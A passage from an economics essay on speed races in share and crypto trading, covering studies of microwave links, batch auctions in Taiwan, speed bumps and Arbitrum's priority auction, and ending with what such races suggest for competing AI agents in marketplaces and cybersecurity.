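The Stockholm and rain studies are compatible because the effect of speed depends on who gains it and how they use it. In the United States, the few firms with microwave links mostly used them to accept quotes in New Jersey that a price change in Chicago had just made stale, which raised investors' costs. In Stockholm, most buyers of the new connection were the firms posting the quotes. It helped them avoid such losses, and investors' costs fell. Both results are what one would expect if firms that post quotes pass on part of their losses and savings to investors.

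Few firms only provide quotes or only accept them, however. The draft shows that co-located firms in Stockholm provided the quote in 47 per cent of their trades and accepted somebody else's in the rest. Five seconds after they accepted a quote, the price had on average moved 0.47 basis points past their trade price in their favour. Five minutes after they provided one, they were still ahead by 0.13 basis points, while slower providers were behind by 0.65. How a faster connection affects everyone else depends on the balance between the two activities, which can change with the connection. Brogaard and colleagues suspect that the new service helped most with news from the exchange's own order book and gave little advantage on news about the wider economy, which is the kind a microwave link from Chicago carries.

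Whether a fast firm makes quoting riskier when it closes a price gap between two markets also depends on why the gap opened. If the Chicago future rises on news and a fast firm snipes a stale quote for the New Jersey fund, it takes money from the provider, which makes quoting riskier. Now suppose there is no news, but a pension fund is buying so many of the New Jersey fund's shares that it has pushed their price up to $100.10 while the future hasn't moved. A fast firm that sells shares in New Jersey and buys the future supplies the shares the pension fund wants and brings the price back down, without making quoting riskier.

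In *Toxic Arbitrage*, Foucault, Kozhan and Tham (2017) studied gaps among the exchange rates of three currencies. They call arbitrage "toxic" when it exploits a gap caused by news. Trading cost more on days when a larger share of the gaps came from news, and on days when arbitrageurs were faster relative to the dealers who posted quotes. They conclude that fast arbitrage makes prices more accurate and trading more expensive. However, they compared days rather than studying a single event, and dealers have other reasons to charge more on days with a lot of news.

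A microwave link between Frankfurt and London helped trading in some German shares and hurt it in others. *A tale of two cities* (Scharnowski, Theissen and colleagues, 2019), a working paper revised in 2024, compares German shares that trade in both cities with French shares that traded in London but not in Frankfurt. After the link opened, gaps between the two cities' prices became rarer. In London, fast firms provided more quotes in medium-sized German companies, and investors in those shares benefited. In the largest companies, firms that provided quotes became more likely to lose money on the orders that reached them. The link's delay was the same for both groups of shares, but the effects differed because firms chose to use the link differently. The comparison with French shares accounts for changes that affected all trading in London, but not for news that affected only German companies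 in those months.

### More firms with the same speed

The American microwave links may also have done harm because few firms had them. Rzayev and colleagues cite a model by Bernales (2019) in which fast firms prefer to pick off slow providers' outdated quotes when only a few firms are fast. When many are fast, they compete by posting quotes and use their speed to protect themselves. Rzayev and colleagues' own study covers 2017 and 2018, when microwave links between Frankfurt and London were cheap and many firms had them. Microwaves carried a price between the two cities in about 2.3 milliseconds, compared with 4.2 for fibre.

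Rzayev and colleagues study two upgrades to the trading system in Frankfurt, in July 2017 and April 2018, by comparing shares in London that the upgrades affected with shares that they didn't. Faster transmission made trading cheaper and prices more volatile, and they judge that the first effect outweighs the second. The version published in 2023 is less favourable to speed in general. It finds that fast firms worsened liquidity when the price gap between the cities came from news and improved it when the gap came from a burst of buying or selling, as Foucault, Kozhan and Tham would predict.

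Rzayev and colleagues treat speed and differences in speed as the same thing, arguing that only fast firms can use a faster exchange. The distinction matters for judging the arms race. An upgrade to the exchange's own system shortens the trip for every firm that trades there, so it is a better test than rain or a premium connection of what happens when all the rivals speed up together. On that reading, the Frankfurt upgrades are evidence against the claim that an equal gain in speed achieves nothing, and the Nordic upgrade of 2010 suggests that such a gain can even do harm. Menkveld and Zoican's theory allows for either result, depending on how often news arrives.

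*Competition among high-frequency traders, and market quality* (Breckenfelder, 2019) found that when HFT firms competed, they speculated more, liquidity got worse and short-term volatility rose. This is a reason to doubt that more fast firms always improve markets. The paper compared trading with and without competition between HFT firms, and used a change in the minimum price step to separate the effect of competition from that of HFT's growing market share. Firms choose which stocks to compete in, so the results may partly reflect those choices.

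His result and the model by Bernales could both be right if the first few fast firms mainly compete over stale quotes and a larger number have to find other ways to make money. The American evidence fits the second part of this explanation, because the harm faded once anyone could subscribe to the microwave prices. None of these studies follows a single market from one fast firm to many, so the number of fast firms at which conditions improve, if there is one, remains unknown.

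### Who keeps the gains

The evidence is more consistent on whether speed makes a firm more money. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues found in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017) that HFT firms in Sweden had large and lasting differences in trading performance. They measured each firm's speed by how quickly it could accept another trader's quote after someone had accepted its own quote in the same share. A firm's speed relative to its rivals explained much of the difference in performance, and firms that became faster after co-location upgrades then performed better. The firms' total trading revenue did not fall as the market became faster.

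One would expect these results from a race over a fixed prize, in which a firm that moves up takes money from a firm that moves down. But firms chose whether to upgrade, so the faster connection may not explain all of a firm's improvement. A firm that buys the best connection may also be hiring better programmers in the same month, and both would improve its results.

Relative speed also matters to brokers, who have to trade against HFT firms. *Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders* (Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide, 2026) studies 11,724 large orders that brokers and other non-HFT firms carried out in small pieces on European exchanges in May 2013. Without co-location, an order cost nearly 5 basis points more for every 10 percentage points of it that HFT firms traded by accepting the broker's quotes, but over 3 basis points less for every 10 percentage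 points that the broker traded by accepting HFT firms' quotes.

Co-location protected brokers when they traded for themselves. Those orders cost about 6 basis points less than similar orders from brokers outside the data centre, a saving of €600 on a trade of €1 million. Orders that co-located brokers handled for customers showed no such saving. Sagade and colleagues think that brokers watch customers' orders less closely, or that customers choose unsuitable programs for those orders. Brokers chose whether to co-locate, so part of the saving may arise because better brokers co-locate. But that can't easily explain why their customers didn't save too.

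Investors therefore gain from a trading firm's speed mainly when the firm uses it to post better quotes and has to compete for their business. If the firm uses a speed advantage that its rivals lack to take stale quotes, investors pay more. The known effects on spreads are small, about 2 per cent in Stockholm and 5 per cent when rain disrupted microwave links, but they are enough to reject the strict claim that speed only changes which firm wins.

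A narrower spread does not by itself show that the spending on speed is worthwhile, because the studies measure what investors pay to trade and leave out what firms pay for towers, chips and premium connections. In Stockholm, investors saved 8 kronor on a trade of half a million kronor, but market makers paid the exchange an extra fee for the connection that may have made this saving possible. The small delay that Baldauf and Mollner considered, on every message except cancellations, could protect providers from snipers without a premium connection. But if most of the connection's benefit comes from managing inventory, as Brogaard and colleagues believe, the delay would replace only part of that benefit.

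## Trials of rules meant to stop the race

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to process orders in short batch auctions instead of one at a time. A few exchanges have run batch auctions, but no large exchange has run its main market on auctions as short as the ones they propose. Other exchanges have tried short delays instead. One blockchain now sells a head start to the highest bidder.

### How a frequent batch auction works

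In a frequent batch auction, the exchange divides the day into short intervals, for instance a tenth of a second each. Traders can send, change and cancel orders throughout the interval, but nothing trades until it ends. The exchange then finds the price at which all the buy and sell orders balance, and carries out every trade at that price. Unfilled orders stay in the book for the next auction. As Budish describes it, orders are still ranked by price and then by time, but all orders from the same interval count as having arrived together.

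A small head start seldom matters under this rule. Suppose the interval is 100 milliseconds and some firms see the Chicago price 100 microseconds before everybody else. If the price moves halfway through the interval, even the slowest provider has nearly 50 milliseconds to cancel its quote. The lead helps only if the news reaches the fast firms in the last 100 microseconds, or one thousandth of the interval, because the others then see it too late to respond before the auction. Under continuous trading, the lead helps every time. In general, a lead of δ matters for a share δ/τ of news, where τ is the interval's length. For news that comes from the auction's own prices, the share is zero, because the exchange publishes those prices once per interval and everybody has until the next auction to react.

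The table compares a lead of 100 microseconds with a lead of two milliseconds, roughly the time microwave links saved over fibre between Chicago and New Jersey.

| Interval | Average wait for an auction | How often a 100-microsecond lead matters | How often a 2-millisecond lead matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | 1% | 20% |
| 100 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds | 0.1% | 2% |
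| 1 second | half a second | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 0.002% | 0.04% |

In an auction, a sniper makes a good profit from even last-moment news only if no other sniper has it. Suppose the provider in New Jersey is still offering 100 shares at $100.01 when the fund's value jumps to $100.10. Under continuous trading, the first sniper to arrive pays $100.01. In an auction, a sniper that bids $100.01 loses to one that bids $100.05, and competition pushes the price close to $100.10, which the provider receives.

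In the earlier example, the price jumped 10 times a minute, by 3 cents each time, and speed cost each firm 5 cents a minute. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, a firm with a two-millisecond lead could use it on 2 per cent of the jumps and would make at most 0.6 cents a minute, so the faster link would not pay for itself. If two firms bought the link, they would bid against each other and make almost nothing.

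### Taiwan gives up its auctions

For years the Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large exchange that relied mainly on batch auctions. It held one every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. If the theory is right, the switch should have exposed providers to snipers and made trading more expensive.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that this happened in the shares of the largest companies. The study covered Taiwan's 100 largest listed companies from November 2019 to July 2020. Because the switch came in the same month as the pandemic's worst market turmoil, it compared them with similar companies in South Korea, which had responded to the pandemic in much the same way and had not changed its trading rules. After the switch, adverse selection rose substantially. The rest of what investors pay, which covers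 providers' other costs and their profits, fell by less, so trading cost more overall.

Indriawan and colleagues also divided the companies into three groups by trading volume. Adverse selection rose in all three, but by far the most in the most heavily traded shares. In the least traded third, a fall in the other costs offset this rise, so investors paid about the same as before.

Lee, Riccò and Wang studied the same switch and came to a more favourable view of continuous trading. According to Aldridge's summary of their 2026 article, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade, and their prices reflected information better. These shares also rose by more than general market movements would explain, presumably because investors will pay more for a share they can sell easily. Large companies' share prices reflected information only marginally better. Faster traders captured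 more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in the shares of smaller companies.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because most of the gains that Lee and co-authors found were in companies too small to be included in the other study. Size may matter because small companies' shares attract fewer races. In the London data, shares in large British companies had a race about once a minute, while the least traded shares in the sample had almost none. When there is little sniping, batching gives liquidity providers little protection but still makes everyone wait for the next auction. Small companies could therefore gain from continuous trading even if sniping makes it more expensive for large ones.

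Continuous trading did not clearly make large companies' share prices more accurate. Some of Indriawan and colleagues' measures improved, some got worse and others stayed the same. Trading volume rose, but they think snipers probably caused the increase. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the switch narrowed spreads and raised volume. Citadel Securities is one of the largest trading firms and makes its money mostly under continuous trading. The independent study also found higher volume, but extra trades by snipers do not benefit investors.

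Neither side has a clean experiment. Traders also got new order types on the day of the switch, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024). One was the immediate-or-cancel order, which snipers in London typically use. Spreads are also hard to compare across the two systems, because an auction has no standing quotes of the usual kind. Indriawan and colleagues reasonably substituted the best unfilled orders after each auction, but an error in that substitute would look like an effect of the switch.

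### Five seconds is a long time

Taiwan's interval was fifty times as long as the tenth of a second in Budish and colleagues' example. An investor who arrived at a random moment waited an average of two and a half seconds for an auction, instead of a twentieth of a second. The longer interval added hardly any protection, because at a tenth of a second a 100-microsecond lead already matters only one time in a thousand. Taiwan therefore compared continuous trading with a form of batching that had nearly all the predicted benefits but far longer waits.

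Between 2010 and 2014 Taiwan's exchange cut the interval between auctions in four steps, from 25 seconds to 5. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the cuts improved the market overall. A 2017 draft of the paper compared trading in up to 89 large companies in the six months before and after each cut. Daily trades per company rose from about 510 to 1,230, and the price moved almost 40 per cent less for a given value of trading. The share of auctions that produced a trade fell from 80 per cent to 37.

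The best interval between auctions depends on what one wants from a market. In the draft, prices were most accurate with auctions every 25 seconds and most stable with auctions every 10 seconds, and trading was easiest with auctions every 5 seconds. When Twu and Wang weighted accuracy, stability and ease of trading equally, the five-second interval came out best overall. A regulator who cared only about accuracy would have chosen 25 seconds, although few of the changes in accuracy were statistically significant.

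They then put Taiwanese data into two theoretical formulas for the best interval between auctions. Fricke and Gerig's formula, which balances the risk that prices drift in the meantime against the benefit of collecting more orders, gave one to three seconds. Du and Zhu's formula, which balances the harm from waiting against investors' tendency to trade too cautiously when they will soon have another chance, gave 13 to 78 milliseconds. The results differ by a factor of more than 200 at the extremes, so theory offers little guidance on the exact interval, but both imply that five seconds was too long.

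Twu and Wang preferred an interval of about two seconds, partly because they feared that an interval of a few milliseconds would start a speed race. Their fear is reasonable for a 13-millisecond interval, because a two-millisecond lead would matter for about 15 per cent of news. In the earlier example, that lead would be worth up to 4.6 cents a minute, close to the 5 cents that speed costs. With a 78-millisecond interval, it would be worth less than a cent.

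Holding auctions one second apart might change very little for ordinary investors. Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, took a sequence of orders from a continuous market and matched them in such auctions. The trades and prices were nearly the same. This can't show what batching would do to spreads, because traders would send different orders under different rules, but it suggests that waiting a second loses little of the information in the orders.

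The evidence from Taiwan doesn't refute the theory. Adverse selection rose when the auctions ended, especially in the busiest shares, as one would expect if sniping was the cause. The gains for smaller companies are a good reason not to trade every share in auctions five seconds apart, and perhaps a reason to leave thinly traded shares out of any reform. But no large exchange has run its main market on auctions a tenth of a second apart, so the proposal is still untested.

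### Auctions that borrow their prices

Several European exchanges, including one of Cboe's, run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. These auctions grew after new European Union rules limited trading in dark pools. The EU's securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), then investigated them.

Aldridge reports that ESMA found in 2019 that traders had pegged 99.9 per cent of the orders they sent to the auctions, meaning that each order's price automatically followed a price set elsewhere. About 80 per cent of orders traded at the midpoint of the spread in the continuous market. ESMA proposed to classify systems that trade only at the midpoint as not helping to form prices.

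Aldridge concludes that such auctions "do not perform price discovery; they consume it." This is a fair description of the European auctions. A trader who uses one avoids paying the spread but relies on other traders' quotes in the continuous market to set the midpoint, and would have no reference price if that market closed.

Auctions can set prices by themselves. Taiwan's did so for years, because traders there had no continuous market in the same shares to copy from. European traders can easily copy a price and would have to work to improve on it, so it isn't surprising that nearly all of them copy. The European auctions also don't stop the race, since snipers can still race for stale quotes in the continuous market that runs alongside them.

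The United States has moved in the same direction as Europe. In 2021 the SEC allowed Cboe to add batch auctions to BYX, one of its smaller exchanges, alongside the continuous order book. Indriawan and colleagues warn that such a trial will be hard to interpret. If patient investors move to the auctions and impatient ones stay behind, trading costs will differ between the two groups even if the auction rules themselves have no effect.

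### Speed bumps

A speed bump is much simpler to add than an auction. The best-known one belongs to the American exchange IEX, which delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds.

An equal delay doesn't protect an ordinary quote. If a provider's cancellation and a sniper's order would have reached the exchange together, they still reach it together, 350 microseconds later. With ten equally fast firms, the provider still loses nine races in ten. The delay does protect pegged orders, because IEX updates those itself and doesn't delay its own computers. When the price changes on another exchange, IEX can move its pegged orders before any sniper's order arrives. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2026) describes the delay as a protection for orders already in the book rather than a cure for winner-take-all competition.

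When IEX applied to become a stock exchange, rivals objected that its delayed quotes would violate American rules requiring an exchange's official quotes to be immediately available. The SEC approved the application in June 2016, reasoning that such a short delay makes no practical difference.

Some exchanges have proposed delaying only the orders that would take a quote, while letting providers cancel immediately. Baldauf and Mollner found that a similar design would end sniping in theory. In 2019 Cboe asked to introduce such a delay, of four milliseconds, on its exchange EDGA. The delay would have given a provider using fibre from Chicago enough time to cancel before a sniper using microwave could trade.

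Opponents complained that the rule favoured providers over everybody else and would make their quotes unreliable. Suppose an investor sends orders to five exchanges at once to buy all the shares on offer. Four of the orders trade immediately. The provider on the fifth exchange sees those trades, infers that a large buyer is in the market, and cancels its publicly displayed offer during the fifth order's four-millisecond delay, so the investor cannot buy those shares. In February 2020 the SEC rejected the proposal because Cboe had not shown that the delay would avoid unfair discrimination.

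The objection is sound for large investors, but they would not necessarily be worse off overall. A provider who can cancel in time should offer a narrower spread, and the investor gains from that on every trade that goes through. The net effect depends on how often providers cancel because of public news and how often they cancel because they have spotted a large buyer. A shorter delay would favour investors in this respect, since it gives providers less time to watch for trades elsewhere.

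A delay on one exchange can also shift the problem to another. Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, cite a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay concentrates informed trading on the exchange without one. Providers on the delayed exchange could then offer better prices partly because providers elsewhere face more informed traders. A study of the delayed exchange alone would overstate the rule's benefits.

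An exchange could instead delay messages from fast connections so that everyone's arrive together. Alqithami (2026), in *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks*, points out that this slows the whole system to the speed of its most distant member. Firms would no longer have a reason to buy faster links. But if the exchange still processed messages one at a time, the delay would save money for the firms and not for investors, like the enforced truce in the earlier example.

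### Selling the head start

Cryptocurrency traders also race to be first, and their markets show how batching can go wrong. The Ethereum blockchain collects transactions into blocks about twelve seconds apart, like a very slow batch auction, except that the transactions in a block do not all trade at one price. They take effect one after another, in an order chosen by a participant called a block builder, so traders pay to be near the front. Adadurov and colleagues cite an estimate that traders and others extracted $540 million over 32 months by exploiting the order of transactions. Batching removes the reward for speed, but somebody still profits from the sequence of trades unless the whole batch trades at a single price.

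Arbitrum is a faster network that runs on top of Ethereum. A single computer, the sequencer, orders its transactions, and until April 2025 it did so by arrival time. Messages reach the sequencer over public networks with unpredictable delays, so a better cable is of limited use. Traders instead send many copies of the same transaction, hoping one arrives quickly. The first copy to arrive wins and the rest fail, but the sender pays a fee for each failure. The blockchain records these failures, so anyone can see the kind of data that researchers in London needed a regulator's legal powers to obtain.

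Capponi and Zhu model this as a contest in which a trader's chance of winning equals its share of all the copies sent. Suppose N traders compete for a prize V. In equilibrium their total spending on copies is

V × (N − 1)/N

Five traders competing for a 25-cent prize spend 20 cents in total, and each keeps 1 cent. Total spending is less than the prize because the number of traders is fixed, but it approaches the full prize as that number grows.

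On 17 April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctions a head start to traders one minute at a time. Traders submit secret bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. For the next minute the sequencer handles the winner's transactions as they arrive and delays everyone else's by 200 milliseconds. The winner can resell access to other traders. The auction proceeds go to the treasury of the organisation that governs Arbitrum.

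In the model, the auction leads the winner to add copies, because a trader with a head start gains more from each extra copy. The losers cut more copies than the winner adds, so the total falls.

Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four other networks for two months before and two months after the change. They counted a transaction as a repeat if the same sender had sent an identical one within two seconds. Repeats on Arbitrum fell by about 0.70 standard deviations relative to the other networks. A separate estimate that uses only Arbitrum's data and adjusts for trading volume and fees implies a fall of 36 to 44 per cent.

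Traders sent fewer copies, however, but paid more in total because they were now buying the head start in the auction. Capponi and Zhu measure the platform's revenue as the winning bidders' payments plus the fees on failed repeats, so it is a fair measure of what traders paid to compete for first place. This revenue rose by 0.71 to 0.73 standard deviations relative to the other networks. Arbitrum's own data imply an increase of 81 to 136 per cent.

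Bidding still wastes less than sending thousands of useless copies, which take up room on the network that other people could use. A bid only moves money from a trader to Arbitrum's treasury. The saving could be larger on a stock exchange, because firms there spend the money on cables and engineers rather than on fees.

Some duplication remained. Traders outside the express lane failed more often after the change. Capponi and Zhu also cite a study by Messias and Ferreira Torres, which found that a few users dominated the express lane and that many of its transactions failed. The main comparison is limited because it involves one network that changed and four that didn't, over only four months, and because the repeats include automatic resubmissions unrelated to a race. Those resubmissions should be about as common on the other networks, so they probably make the result less precise rather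 than produce it.

For investors, selling priority works much like the tax on speed in the earlier example. The prize is as large as before, and the platform collects more of it. Adadurov and colleagues mention two designs that would pass the auction's proceeds to liquidity providers. That could lower investors' costs, because providers who receive the snipers' payments have smaller losses to recover through the spread.

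### Laboratory and simulated markets

None of the trials on stock exchanges measured how much firms spent on speed. A laboratory experiment can measure this because the experimenter sells the speed. In an experiment that Aldrich and López Vargas published in 2020, people traded in an artificial market and could pay for a faster connection to the exchange. Some sessions used continuous trading and others used batch auctions. With batch auctions, participants bought less speed and sniped less, trading cost less, and spreads were steadier.

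This is the most direct evidence that batch auctions would reduce both spending on speed and investors' costs. But it comes from a market that closely follows Budish and colleagues' model, so it mainly shows that real people respond to the model's incentives as predicted. It can't show how much of the cost of trading on a real exchange comes from sniping.

In Wah and Wellman's computer simulations, one share trades on two exchanges, and ordinary traders learn the best price across both only after a delay. An infinitely fast trader sees both prices at once and profits whenever a bid on one exchange exceeds an offer on the other. Its presence reduced the total gains from trading, even with its own profits included. Periodic auctions removed its opportunities. Adadurov and colleagues note that the auctions also brought a gain unrelated to speed, because they collected orders before matching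 them.

A small example shows where that gain comes from. Two buyers value a share at $103 and $101, and two sellers will accept no less than $102 and $100. Under continuous trading, the $103 buyer might happen to meet the $102 seller, and the $101 buyer the $100 seller. Each trade creates a $1 benefit, for a total of $2. An auction would match the $103 buyer with the $100 seller and leave the other two out, for a total benefit of $3.

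In Aldridge's own simulations the ranking is reversed, and a continuous market with a visible order book gives traders 52 per cent more total benefit than batch auctions. The model varies what traders can see and the order in which the market serves them, and waiting reduces every trader's benefit. Under batching, even the most urgent traders wait half an interval on average. The result is a reason to avoid long intervals, but it has little bearing on a 50-millisecond wait, which no human investor would notice.

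The results from artificial and real markets conflict most sharply for Taiwan's smaller companies. Batch auctions made trading cheaper in the laboratory, yet these companies' shares became easier to trade when the auctions ended. The laboratory had frequent news and traders ready to exploit it. A small company's shares may go for minutes without either, and an auction then delays trading without preventing any sniping. The two kinds of evidence agree for the busiest shares, which are most like the laboratory market.

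The findings on stability are harder to reconcile. Alqithami cites research in which batching made trading cheaper but prices more volatile, while in the laboratory spreads, the gaps between offers to buy and sell, were steadier. These findings could both be true, because prices can jump more from one auction to the next even if the spread stays constant.

### Why exchanges keep the race going

If batch auctions would make trading shares in large companies cheaper, an exchange that adopted them should win customers. Budish, Lee and Shim have studied why this hasn't happened. In his talk, Budish explains their theory, which is specific to American stock exchanges.

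An American share can trade on any exchange, and brokers can easily compare prices across all of them. Competition has therefore driven the trading fee down to about $0.0001 a share for each side, or one cent on 100 shares. Exchanges earn much more by selling speed. Co-location, fast data and fast connections bring the American stock exchanges over $1 billion a year in total. Each exchange is the only seller of fast access to its own computers, so its rivals can't undercut it.

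In the model, a single exchange that switched to batch auctions would offer investors better prices. Brokers would send their clients' orders there, so the exchange could charge a trading fee and make a profit. Other exchanges would learn from its success. Once several offered batch auctions, competition would drive the fee back to zero and nobody would pay for speed any more, so all the exchanges would earn less than they do now.

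Suppose five exchanges each earn $200 million a year from selling speed. One of them could switch to matching rules that stop the race and make $600 million in the first year, before the others copied it, and nothing after that. If it looks more than three years ahead and doesn't discount the future much, it will keep its current rules. Budish calls this cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Exchanges can maintain this cooperation much more easily than trading firms because they can't change their matching rules in secret. Trading firms can't keep a truce over speed, since any of them could secretly buy a faster link.

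Under the theory, the exchanges can all keep continuous trading but don't have to. An exchange with few speed customers has less to lose from switching, which may help explain why Cboe chose one of its smaller exchanges for its auctions. The theory also doesn't explain Taiwan, where the exchange faced almost no competition for trading in its shares. Indriawan and colleagues suggest a simpler motive there, which is that exchanges earn more when people trade more, and continuous trading raised volume. In London, races accounted for about a fifth of trading, so an exchange that ended them could lose some of its trading fees as well as its income from speed.

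Capponi and Zhu argue that selling priority could overcome exchanges' resistance, because Arbitrum's revenue went up when it did so. An exchange might well accept a reform that pays it, but it would then earn money directly from the prize for being fastest and have even less reason to adopt rules that make the prize smaller.

Investors also exert little pressure for change, because each of them loses so little. Budish thinks that a regulator could certainly end the race by requiring every exchange to use batch auctions, but that a smaller intervention might be enough. If the regulator made it worthwhile for one exchange to adopt them first, the others would have to follow or lose their customers.

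## What the race suggests about AI agents acting for rivals

Trading firms race because each would be at a disadvantage if its program were slower than its rivals', and the owners of AI agents could end up in the same position. Even if every agent serves its owner faithfully and competently, all the owners can be worse off than if every agent had been slower. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes a similar point about risks that arise from many AI systems together, which "don't require any single AI system to behave badly".

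This is a claim about what can happen, and plenty of loyal agents will do their owners nothing but good. Four conditions produced the race in trading:

- **The first to act takes the whole prize.** If the best offer won instead, a small lead would be worth little.
- **Rivals see the same signal at nearly the same time.** A firm that alone knows something has no reason to save microseconds.
- **Speed is for sale.** If nobody could get faster, chance would pick the winner at no cost.
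- **Nobody can commit to stop.** A firm that gives up its fast link can't be sure that its rivals have done the same.

These four conditions explain why firms spend money on speed. In trading, most of that money is wasted, but another race could meet all four conditions and still do some good.

### One bargain a day

Suppose an online marketplace lists one item a day at 100 below its value and sells it to the first AI buyer to request it. Faster access costs 20 a day, and a buyer without it never beats a buyer with it. If five buyers pay for faster access, each wins one day in five and gains an average of 20 a day, so the cost of access uses up their entire combined gain of 100 a day. A sixth buyer would cut the average gain to 16.7, which is less than access costs, so nobody else joins.

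If all five had kept ordinary access, each would still have won one day in five and kept the 20. But then any one of them could have bought faster access, won every day and cleared 80. More obedient agents wouldn't help, because each owner wants its agent to be first.

Now suppose the item is a leaking drum of solvent. It is still a bargain worth 100 to whoever buys it, but it does 60 of damage to other people's goods if it stays in the warehouse until a buyer with ordinary access arrives. A buyer with faster access removes it in time. The table compares the damage prevented with the money spent on speed. It leaves out the 100 because that only passes from the seller to the winning buyer.

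| Damage that faster removal prevents | Net benefit with one fast buyer | Net benefit with five fast buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −100 |
| 60 | 40 | −40 |
| 150 | 130 | 50 |

When the damage is 60, the 20 spent by the first buyer saves goods worth 60, and the other 80 only determines which buyer gets the bargain. When the damage is 150, the race is better overall than having no fast buyers, although the five buyers only break even. The warehouse also pays five times what its protection needs to cost, through the low price of the drum. Additional fast buyers are useful mainly as backups. If each buyer is out of action one day in ten, a second one prevents another 5.4 of the 60 in damage on average, which is less than the 20 it spends.

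Some uses of AI resemble the leaking drum more than the ordinary bargain. The table below gives a rough judgement of how far each condition holds in share trading and in three settings where AI agents might act for rivals.

| | Share trading | AI agents buying and selling | Attack and defence of software | Military decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to act takes the prize | Yes | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
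| Rivals see the same signal | Yes | Often | Once a flaw is public | Partly |
| Speed is for sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can commit to stop | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Mostly |
| Acting sooner prevents damage | Hardly ever | Seldom | Yes, for defenders | Yes, but it can also cause damage |
| Somebody controls the clock | The exchange | The marketplace | The software's maker, in part | Nobody |

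### AI agents buying and selling

The clearest evidence that AI agents could start a speed race comes from a simulated market. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had AI assistants shop for restaurant meals and building work for imaginary customers, while other AI agents represented the businesses. The assistants could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay.

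Every model in the test strongly favoured the first offer it received. Assistants accepted first offers 60 to 100 per cent of the time and third offers almost never. In some conditions, assistants based on GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 never waited for a second offer. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage, more than anything else they measured. They warn of "an arms race for response speed" in which businesses neglect price and quality.

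An exchange has a rule that gives the sale to the first to answer. The simulated market had no such rule, so the shoppers' assistants could have waited for more offers, but they didn't. A business's agent serves its owner well by answering quickly, but a shopper's assistant that takes the first offer makes a mistake that hurts its owner. A race that depends on this mistake would end once developers corrected it. The models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and later researchers have treated the habit as a defect to screen for. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents choose among bookings, measures a model's preferences only if the model first gets past the first-offer bias.

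The mistake could be expensive for customers until developers correct it. When an assistant received a hundred search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting more unsuitable businesses makes an assistant more likely to get an unsuitable offer first and accept it.

A real market of this kind would easily meet the other conditions for a race. A shopper's request can reach many businesses at once, and a business can pay for a faster model or more computing power. But the businesses in the simulation did not learn from earlier sales or invest in speed, so the experiment showed a large reward for being fast but not that businesses would compete for it.

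AI agents can also compete by analysing information better, and then the reward for an upgrade may shrink as rivals improve, which would slow an arms race. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) models investors who use AI to analyse public information. Once rivals trade on what their AI has worked out, the price reflects it, and anyone can see the price. In the paper's numerical example, the benefit of a more powerful AI falls from 0.0233 to 0.0102 as such AI becomes widespread.

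*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, the institution that is undecided about adopting AI earns just enough from it to cover the cost, but any institution that stops upgrading falls behind, so spending keeps growing while the net gain stays at zero. One reason for the difference is that this model includes career concerns, which add a penalty for lagging behind competitors. Sniping is closer to this model, because a firm that learns the news from a price move is too late to profit from it.

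Speed might even help both sides of a bargain. Tomašev and colleagues, who coined the term "high-frequency negotiation", suggest that the extra computing could go into reconciling what different people want. Two assistants that exchange a thousand proposals in a second may find a deal that neither user would have had the patience to look for. But Tomašev and colleagues also cite early evidence that the more capable assistant gets the better deal for its user. People who pay for a stronger assistant would then be paying partly for an advantage over the other party, as trading firms do when they pay for a faster cable.

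### Attackers and defenders

When a company announces a flaw in its software, defenders and attackers learn of it at the same time, and defenders race to install the fix before attackers use the flaw to break in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the time available to fix a flaw after its disclosure had shrunk to days in some cases and would probably shrink further. Both sides can pay to become faster, and defenders can't rely on criminals to keep a promise to slow down.

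Unlike a trader who snipes a quote, a defender who fixes a software flaw sooner prevents real damage, so software flaws resemble the leaking drum. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that AI may help defenders most by shortening the time it takes to fix flaws. It cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that attackers exploited a software flaw in 20 per cent of breaches and abused login details in 22 per cent. Most of the exploited flaws may not have been new, so a defender could prevent many attacks by installing known fixes a week sooner, without having to compete over microseconds.

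*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue, which each flaw leaves when an attacker exploits it or a defender fixes it. Without AI, attackers exploit 2.06 flaws per unit of time. If AI makes both attack and defence four times faster, the typical number of open flaws stays the same, but everything in the model happens four times as often, which implies about 8 exploits per unit of time. If only the attackers speed up, the rate rises to 13.23.

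An equal gain in speed is therefore worse here than in the basic model of trading, where faster firms leave the prize unchanged. News sets the number of price jumps in that model, while in the software model AI also brings new flaws to light faster. A defender who fails to keep up suffers most of all, so it is right to spend the money, even though everyone except the attackers would prefer that neither side had sped up. (Researchers built these models to study software, so the comparison with trading is an inference.)

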